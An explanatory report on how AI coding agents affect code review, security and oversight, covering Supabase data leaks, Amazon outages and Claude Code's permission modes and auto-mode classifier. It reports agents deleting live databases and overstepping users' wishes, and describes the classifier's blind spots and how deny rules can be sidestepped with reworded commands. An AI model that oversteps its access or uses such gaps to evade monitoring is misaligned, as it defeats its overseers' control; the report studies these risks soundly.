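The total number of pull requests tripled, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading of a good change, and the data don't distinguish them from approvals that took ten seconds. But it seems unlikely that twice as many changes as before needed no comment.

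Careful review never got faster than it was before the rise. At that time, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes were merged without careful review.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The company's quality figures barely changed. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. A manager could read this as proof that AI code was fine and that people had been reviewing too much.

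The same revert and merge rates would appear if the code had got worse and fewer people were checking it. Two companies might each merge 1,000 changes a month, with serious faults in 25 changes at the first and 100 at the second. If each company notices and reverts 20 of the faulty changes, both have a revert rate of 2%. Thinner review can move a company from the first position towards the second, because it lets more faults through and leaves fewer people who know the code well enough to trace a problem to the change that caused it. The merge rate is an even weaker signal, since people who approve changes without reading them will merge nearly everything.

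Programmers may also find it quicker to ask an agent to fix a faulty change than to revert it, and the fix counts as a new pull request. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether people were fixing old bugs or new ones. Developers did open more fixes soon after merging AI-authored changes than after merging others, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was no larger than chance would produce.

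A third possibility is that the old reviews rarely caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert. In that case, the company lost little protection when it cut back on them. The researchers claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they warn that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

### Bugs, incidents and releases elsewhere

Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) does count bugs, and its results are much worse. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about what they can't see. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

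| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The review figure measures how long a task stays in review, including the time it waits for attention, so it doesn't mean people spend five times as long reading. The 31.3% is growth in a share or count that Faros doesn't give, so it could mean a rise from 10 unreviewed changes in a hundred to 13.

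The two incident figures are also inconsistent with each other. If incidents per month rose by a factor of 1.58 and incidents per pull request by a factor of 3.43, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that developers merged 16.2% more. Faros includes any measure with data from at least six companies, so the two figures may describe different sets of companies. The bug figures are consistent, since 54% more bugs per developer and 28.7% more per pull request imply about 20% more pull requests per developer.

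Those bug figures are the more believable evidence of a decline, but the method can't show that AI caused it. AI use mostly rose over time, so the comparison is close to a before-and-after one and can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those two years. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use. Pull requests grew by 51.3% on average, which may account for some of the extra bugs per pull request. Faros says it still has to examine this.

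Another sign of a bottleneck is that developers who adopt AI agents increase their commits far more than their releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools in private. Developers who had moved from autocomplete to agents that work unattended made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

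Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage of the work needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate that the two replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (at zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort). If the two count equally at the start, output at the next stage is:

```text
output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)
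```

With code and human effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights on code and human effort are an assumption for this example. Output would always have a limit under other weights too, though the limit would be different. If human effort counted for only a tenth, the limit would be about 2.15.

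The data do not separate the effect of review from that of other human stages. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level but commits rose to only 2.8 times, so much of the increase disappears before anyone could review the code. Some of that gap may reflect longer code. Review could help explain the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, but deciding what users need also takes human time. The researchers could not measure software quality directly, and most of their data come from public projects.

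### Why public data give conflicting answers

Studies of public projects disagree about whether people have stopped reviewing agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anybody else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied receive more comments on average.

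A developer who asks an agent for a change, looks at the result and merges it can be counted either as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving her own. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it. Those who ran many agents at once had the lowest review rate, which fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% among projects that stayed active. Human comments per thousand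 lines also fell on both AI-assisted and other pull requests, so people seem to be giving each line less attention even when an agent had no visible part in it.

To explain such contradictions, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, had language models label passages in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal model from the labels by hand. Their central claim is that whether software gets better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review, rather than on AI itself. This fits the evidence above, but the model is based on what programmers write about review, not what they do. The researchers present it as a theory for others to test.

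### What reviewers lose when they did not write the code

A programmer reviewing a colleague's change usually knows where he is strong and where he tends to rush, and she can ask him why he did something odd. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), written with researchers at Lund University, argues that she loses these advantages when a model writes the code. The model may have guessed at a database migration but handled the login code easily, and she can't tell this from how the code looks. She can ask the agent for its reasons, but it may only produce a plausible explanation that fits the finished code. Without clues about where to look, she has to read every line equally carefully.

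JetBrains proposes that review tools mark the risk of each part of a change, so that reviewers can put more effort into the riskier parts. It developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more professionals. Nobody has yet shown that this helps reviewers find more faults, and a model's risk estimates for its own code could be wrong in the same places as the code.

Programmers also learn things by writing code that a diff doesn't show. If the shop's programmer had written the loyalty discount by hand, she would have had to find where the program calculates prices, and she might have come across the refund page. She would also have known which cases she had left out, whereas someone who reads only the finished change has to work out what is missing.

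The best evidence on this loss comes from Anthropic's trial with 52 engineers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that the engineers completed two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, and those without one averaged 67%. That gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance would rarely produce it (p = 0.01). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

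The gap was widest on debugging questions, Anthropic reports, and debugging is the skill a reviewer most needs. One likely reason is that the engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors and had to solve them on their own, according to the trade site PPC Land. How participants used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But each of these groups was small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so weaker engineers may have been more inclined to have it write the code.

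The trial lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, not a coding agent, as The Decoder points out. Agents leave the programmer even less to do, which could make the effect larger.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Contractor and Reyes gave an assistant to some of their 211 participants, who then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. Trials with 1,222 people in total found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations. The gains were mainly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses were mainly among people who asked for solutions. None of the trials assigned people to one way of asking, so personality or ability could explain the pattern.

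Evidence from outside the laboratory is also inconclusive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Those with stronger signs of AI use in their practice records tended to improve more slowly, except for users on the rosters of two elite competitions. If people learn little from code they ask for and accept, the habit of not reading it could slowly reduce their ability to review code when they need to. A company would notice this only years later, when its juniors became its reviewers.

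### Choosing what to read

If people can't read everything, they should read where it is most likely to pay. A simple rule compares the loss that reading can be expected to prevent with the cost of reading:

```text
read the change when   p × d × L > c

p = chance that the change contains a serious fault
d = chance that reading finds the fault
L = loss the fault would cause if nobody found it
c = cost of reading the change
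```

The value of p should be the chance that a fault remains after the tests and any AI review. Suppose p is 4%, a careful reader finds half of such faults, and reading the 300-line change takes an engineer an hour, which costs $120. Reading is then worth the cost when 0.04 × 0.5 × L is more than $120, which means the loss from a fault, L, must be more than $6,000.

| Program | Loss from a serious fault | p × d × L | Worth $120 of reading? |
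|---|---|---|---|
| Private workout log | $200 for an evening of re-entering data | $4 | No |
| Expense tracker for twelve staff | $2,000 for a week of the bookkeeper's time | $40 | No |
| Payment system | $120,000 if it pays 2,000 refunds of $60 twice | $2,400 | Yes |

Some parts of a program can be worth reading when others are not. In the expense tracker, the code that decides who can see whose receipts might be 50 lines long. Reading it takes ten minutes and costs $20, so with the same p and d it is worth reading if the potential loss is above $1,000. A leak of twelve people's receipts could easily cost more than that. Even the private log is worth checking if it contains a password or a key to a service that bills by use.

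For the payment system, one reader may not be enough. After the first reading, the chance that a fault remains is about 2%, so a review by a second, equally good reader is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $120,000, or $1,200. It is worth less if she tends to miss the same faults as the first reader.

The rule can also be used to value an approval given without comments. If a two-minute skim costs $4 and catches one in 20 serious faults, it is worth doing when a fault would cost more than $2,000. Skimming is therefore sensible for many changes, as long as nobody treats the approval as evidence of a careful review. On the payment system, a skim would leave 95% of the risk in place.

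When reviewers don't have time for everything above the threshold, they should start with the changes where p × d × L is largest compared with c. Faros AI gives similar advice without the formula. It recommends human review for security-sensitive code and customer-facing services, allows a trusted agent to review low-risk code, and requires some review before anything merges. Small changes also help, because a reviewer can keep a short diff in her head, which raises d and lowers c.

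### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows p in advance. The threshold in the example is $24,000 if p is 1% and $2,400 if it is 10%. A team can estimate p × d directly by reading a random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip and calculating the share in which it finds a serious fault. If it reads n changes and finds none, it can be about 95% confident that p × d is below 3/n. To show that p × d is below the 2% in the example, it has to read 150 changes without finding a serious fault, which costs $18,000 at $120 each. A new model or a new kind of task can change p, and the team then has to start again.

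The rule also gives the wrong answer when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a fault in a booking app would leak personal data, costing the company $3,000 in repairs and apologies and its customers $50,000. If the company counts only its own loss, reading the change is worth $60, so it doesn't read it. With everybody's losses included, reading is worth $1,060. Managers have little reason to count customers' losses unless laws, contracts or the customers make them pay for the harm. Inside a company, the developer who skips the reading may not be the one called at night to fix the fault.

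An average loss is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a fault could put a small company out of business, its owners have good reason to read code that falls below the threshold for review.

The last problem is that the rule treats reading only as a search for faults. Somebody who has read the code can also change it faster and explain it to others. If an hour of reading saves half an hour of later work, the net cost is $60 and the threshold falls from $6,000 to $3,000. This benefit is easy to leave out because it is small for any single change and hard to measure. A team that applies the rule strictly could reasonably skip reading each of a thousand low-risk changes and end up with a part of the program that nobody understands. It can guard against this by making one person responsible for each important part and having her read enough of the changes to explain how it works, even when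 no single change meets the threshold.

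## What unread code does once it is in use

Users rarely know whether anyone has read a program's code, but they bear much of the loss if the code is faulty. The clearest examples so far are leaks of personal data from apps built by prompt, in which one mistake recurs.

### A database with no access rules

Suppose the firm with twelve staff runs its expense tracker on Supabase, a service that hosts databases and is popular with vibe coders because it takes little setting up. In a traditional design, Anna's browser would ask the firm's own server for her expenses, and code on the server would decide what to send back. Many apps on Supabase have no such server. The page in Anna's browser queries the database directly, using a key that every visitor downloads with the page. This is safe only if the database itself checks, for each row of a table, whether the person asking may see it. The check,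 called row-level security, takes a few lines:

```sql
alter table expenses enable row level security;

create policy "Staff see their own expenses"
  on expenses for select
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The first line blocks all visitors from the table. The rest lets each logged-in user read the rows that carry their own ID. The bookkeeper would need another policy.

If the agent leaves these lines out, the app still works. Anna's page requests only Anna's expenses, so her screen is correct, and so is Ben's. But a stranger who copies the key from the page can send a request without that limit and get everybody's expenses. Clicking through the app won't reveal this, because the app never sends such a request. If the agent includes the first line but no policy, the database returns nothing, every list is empty, and users complain. An owner who judges the app by running it is therefore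 more likely to leave the database open than to leave the lists empty.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral at the end of January 2026. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got into the site's database within minutes on 31 January while browsing like ordinary visitors.

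They opened the JavaScript files that the site sends to every browser and found the address of a Supabase database and its public key. They then asked the database for the names and login tokens of a few agents. With row-level security on, they would have received an empty list or an error. Instead they received the tokens, which would have let them post as those agents. Next they asked for tables that did not exist, and the error messages included the names of real ones. This let them map about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the leak put those accounts at risk too. The data also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

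The repair took a little over three hours and several attempts. Moltbook's first two fixes closed seven tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit any post, and tested this by changing one. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the data before the fix, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same hole independently, so others could have found it too.

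Lovable, which builds apps from a description, had a similar problem a year earlier. Palmer (2025) says in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he found the flaw on 20 March 2025. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws.) More than 170 Lovable apps leaked data, according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* by Superblocks, which has its own app-building tool. Tests of these apps retrieved phone numbers, payment records and developers' keys.

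Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that some apps had access rules that did not fit their purpose. For example, a rule might let any logged-in user read every expense. An automatic check that only tests whether a rule exists would approve it.

The catalogue entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, adds that Lovable disputes it. Lovable's position is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. That is reasonable for programmers, but customers who chose Lovable because they can't program may not know that the rules they are responsible for exist.

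Wiz suggests that tools that generate Supabase databases could turn on row-level security by default. A forgotten policy would then produce an empty list instead of a leak, though an agent might still fill the list by writing a policy that lets everyone read the data. The owner or an agent can also test for leaks without reading code, by requesting data with the public key while logged out, then logging in as one user and requesting another's rows.

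### Counting the flaws

The review by Michels and colleagues cites an Axios report of May 2026 that AI coding tools had exposed sensitive corporate and personal data, so the problem continued after Moltbook. News reports of such leaks don't show how common these faults are.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count the published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* explains that, for each vulnerability, their program finds the faulty code, searches the project's history for the change that introduced it and looks for a coding tool's signature, such as a co-author tag. They had confirmed 74 cases by 20 March 2026, 14 of them critical and 25 high-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 new cases for January, 15 for February and 35 for March.

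The 74 cases are less than 0.2% of the 43,849 advisories, but Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the number is a lower bound and not a ratio, so it doesn't show that AI code is rarely to blame. His example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because most of the AI traces are gone from its history, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Those cases still make up more than a quarter of the total. *Vibe Security Radar*, the project's public page from Georgia Tech SSLab, also notes that only 24% of the advisories it scanned came with a fix, and a fix makes the faulty lines much easier to locate.

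The monthly rise is just as hard to interpret. More AI-written code will contain more flaws even if its quality stays the same, and more projects may be leaving signatures in their history. The count also includes code that somebody reviewed, because a signature identifies only the tool. Zhao's more worrying point, which doesn't depend on the totals, is that models tend to repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one AI-written program can search thousands of others for the same pattern.

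Laboratory tests produce much higher figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests by Veracode, which sells security testing. The rate depends on the tasks chosen, and it can't show whether AI is worse than people unless people do the same tasks. The same paper summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files whose authors had credited them to AI tools. Of these, 12.1% contained at least one detectable weakness, and Python files did worst.

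Agents also introduce weaknesses while working on security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on 675 security-related pull requests generated by AI. Semgrep raised at least one new alert in 104 of them (15.4%). Half of those had three alerts or fewer, while the worst had 109. The most common alert was for a search pattern that an attacker can make extremely slow to run, which could bring a service down. Semgrep can raise false alarms, and these figures include no human pull requests for comparison.

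*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier work and reports that experiments comparing people with and without an AI assistant have had mixed results on whether the assistant makes their code less secure. Although AI-written code often has security faults, the evidence that it has more of them than a programmer's code for the same job is therefore weak. The difference in vibe coding may be mainly that nobody reads the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers trusted AI output too much, skipped reviewing it and rated it as safer than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

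Newer models could change this. Veracode found that newer and larger models were no safer than others, but its tests date from 2025. The most encouraging result from 2026 is the fuzzing test by Shafique and colleagues, in which agent-written Linux utilities had fewer failures than the human-written versions. But those agents were closely supervised, and fuzzing would not have detected Moltbook's fault, because the database never crashed. A better model may be more likely to add access rules without being asked, but someone still has to specify who should see what in a particular firm.

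### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted about six hours and blocked checkout, accounts and prices for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon called a large group of engineers to a meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages.

The Financial Times obtained the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Fortune (2026) adds that the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the document before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

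Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also called such meetings routine.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered a few outages within one week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", since it can include a change that an engineer types herself on an agent's advice. Whoever made the deletion may have been correcting an error or removing an embarrassment. Amazon sells coding agents, so it has a reason to prefer the narrower account.

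Job cuts may also have contributed. Engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). The cause of an earlier outage was also disputed. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, much as Replit's agent had wiped a customer's live database, and the tool was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's mistake in setting access permissions and said it could have happened with any tool, according to GeekWire.

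Afterwards, Amazon made it harder to change its most important systems, though reports differ on how. The Decoder reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to roughly 335 systems. Amazon could run such a programme without a special rule for AI, so this report doesn't contradict its denial.

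The Amazon case is weak evidence about unread code. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has published no data that would let outsiders check the causes. In the only incident Amazon describes in any detail, an engineer trusted an agent's conclusion without checking the wiki it came from. Reading a diff might not have caught the mistake, since the code could have done exactly what the wiki recommended. Faros's inconsistent incident figures are no stronger evidence.

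### Upkeep

Much of the early argument about AI and code quality relied on trends over time. GitClear, a company that sells measurements of programmers' work, used 2023 data to warn of "downward pressure on code quality". Such trends have the same weakness as Faros's before-and-after comparison, and the warning also helps GitClear sell its product.

The study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted the Cursor editor is better designed, and its researchers work at a university. They found 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor instruction file between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the adoption date. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. They then compared how each adopting project changed after adoption with how they would have expected it to change, based on the other projects over the same months. This removes the effects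 of lasting differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | Yes |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Unlikely |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30.3% | Very unlikely |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | Yes |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | Very unlikely |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. With codebase size held constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

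He and colleagues also estimate that a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines a project adds the next month by about a fifth. Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, so it can't be the only reason the gain disappeared. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects that kept editing their Cursor files stayed faster, but their code also accumulated more warnings and complexity.

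The study doesn't compare AI code with purely human code, because nearly half of the Cursor projects showed signs of other AI tools and the matched projects may have used them too. It also can't show whether anyone read the changes. The increase in duplication was small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't confirm the duplication that SlopCodeBench measured when agents worked alone to extend their own programs. People working on these projects may have removed some of the duplicated code. The models date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and He and colleagues caution that complexity measures designed for human readers may be too strict for AI code.

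Code can also get worse and then better without anyone planning it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot introduced a flaw into the open-source project hysteria2 that could have let an attacker run commands. A later change, also made with Copilot's help, removed it. Counting only the flaws introduced would leave out this repair, and checking only the latest version would leave out the period of risk.

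### Who looks after the shared parts

An agent usually builds on open-source packages, which are free code that volunteers and companies publish, and the user may never learn which ones it chose. Koren, Békés and colleagues argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) that this could deprive the people who maintain those packages of support.

Maintainers often benefit when people read their documentation, because readers discover paid products, offer consulting work or spread the maintainer's reputation. When an agent installs the package for someone who never reads the documentation, the maintainer loses these benefits. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a widely used toolkit for styling web pages, reported that documentation traffic was down about 40% since early 2023, even though the toolkit was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down close to 80%. The drop in traffic may not explain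 all of the lost revenue, but it is consistent with agents reducing maintainers' contact with users.

In the economic model that Koren and colleagues build, developers pay to create a package before they know how good it will be. They publish it only if the reward from its users covers the cost of publishing. Agents have two opposite effects. They make new software cheaper to build, because developers can use existing packages more easily, and they reduce the reward for publishing. If v is the share of package use that goes through agents, the model gives:

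```text
reward per user, compared with before      = 1 − v
number of published packages               = 1 − v
reward needed to keep as many developers   = (1 − v)^0.1
```

The exponent 0.1 comes from their estimates of how users and developers respond. At v = 70%, the cost of building a package falls by about 12%, so developers could tolerate an 11% cut in reward. The actual cut is 70%, and the number of published packages falls by the same percentage. With the same estimates, their formula for users' overall benefit gives a loss of about 36%, even after counting the agents' help. Keeping as many developers as before would require each user who works through an agent to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians.

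The result depends on several assumptions. One, in the main version, is that all of a maintainer's reward comes from direct contact with users. But organisations put an estimated $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly through their employees' work, according to a 2024 survey that the paper cites. A company that pays an engineer to maintain a package it needs has no reason to stop because other people use agents. If none of the income came from agents' users, 84% of it would have to be independent of direct contact, and Koren and colleagues think many projects fall well short.

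Koren and colleagues also assume that users switch between direct use and agents more easily than between one package and another. If the two were equally easy, users' gains and losses would cancel out. They had no direct estimate of how easily people switch packages, so they used one from a study of video games. They also leave out the time maintainers already spend on worthless AI-generated reports. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, reported that these made up about 20% of the security reports he received in 2025, and volunteers still had to read them.

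### Programs that would not otherwise exist

Koren and colleagues also assume a fixed number of users, so everyone who uses a package through an agent would otherwise have used it directly. But many vibe-coded programs would not exist without the agent. Suppose 100 people use a package directly, and 233 newcomers who could never have programmed start using it through agents. The agents' share is 70%, as in the example above, but the maintainer still has 100 direct users and loses nothing. If 70 of the original 100 switch to agents instead, the maintainer loses 70% of the reward. Tailwind's traffic fell, so at least some existing users seem to have switched.

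The same reply applies to security faults. The firm with twelve staff was probably never going to pay a programmer for an expense tracker. It would have kept emailing a spreadsheet, and anyone who received it could read everybody's expenses. A tracker with a few faults may be an improvement on that. Comparing its code with a professional's is then the wrong test, though most studies of code quality try to approximate that comparison.

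The reply works best for programs that only their makers use. Moltbook leaked its users' private messages and OpenAI keys, and in that respect they were no better off with it than without it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, so most vibe-coded apps probably have few users and can do little harm. But an app can quickly outgrow its first purpose. The expense tracker's owner might add customers' invoices in the second month, and nothing on the screen would show that the access rules now matter much more.

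## Letting agents act without step-by-step approval

A coding agent can do harm before its code is released, because it runs commands on real systems. For example, an agent trying to get a test to pass might delete an online shop's order database. The diff wouldn't show this, because the agent can delete the database without changing the shop's code. Supervising an agent therefore involves approving its actions as well as reading its code.

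A programmer can skip approving an agent's actions, reading its code, or both. Some might approve every command and merge the diff unread, while others might let the agent run all night and read every line in the morning. Skipping approval is riskier in one respect, because a bad edit is easy to undo and a deleted database or a sent email is not.

### From asking every time to never asking

Claude Code's settings, which Anthropic calls permission modes, range from asking before most actions to hardly asking at all.

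| Setting | What the agent may do without asking | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run commands that change nothing | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | The user decides |
| Auto | Also whatever a second model, the classifier, lets through | The classifier blocks it |
| Don't ask | Read, and run commands the user has listed in advance | Claude Code refuses |
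| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions, such as deleting the whole disk, still need approval |

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's documentation describes a setting in which Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. The user can answer these requests or, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, leave them to a separate reviewer agent. She can also turn off the requests and keep the sandbox, which is much safer than turning off both.

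Lists of allowed commands offer a middle ground between these settings. For example, a user can add a rule that always permits `npm test` to avoid approving each test run. The harness enforces these rules, and Anthropic notes that prompts and instruction files can't change what they allow. But a rule that permits any Python command permits practically everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands. Between half and nearly all of those users had a rule this broad, depending on how Anthropic's percentages are read. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on.

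### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, and most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page. A quick first pass makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower second pass with reasoning.

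If a programmer types "clean up old branches" and the agent prepares a command that deletes every matching branch from the team's server, the classifier should block it. The programmer may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

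In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server.

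The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked". It re-reads them from the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when the harness summarises a long session. Many of the user's prohibitions disappeared this way in the sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold, since deny rules apply in every mode. But deny rules match a command as written, and an agent can often do the same thing with a differently worded command or a script.

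Besides removing step-by-step approval prompts, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so the agent decides more of what the user's request left open.

### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, and by late November it was the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to look harder at a whole plan than at a single command.

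Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. They also gave the same commands to the classifier. Anthropic's published figures imply these counts:

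| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

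The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the owner of a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also chose the commands, and a clearly dangerous command is easier for a classifier to catch than one whose danger depends on what the user meant. Even so, the gap is large enough that approving every step looks like a poor safeguard for most people after the first hour.

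Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the sessions.

A classifier's value depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks off, and for those users a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a clear improvement. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that it is arguably a step back for users who read each command carefully. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's April survey rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. This suggests more caution than the session figures do, but the survey counts each person once, while heavy users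 start many more sessions than others and so weigh more in those figures.

### How long agents run alone

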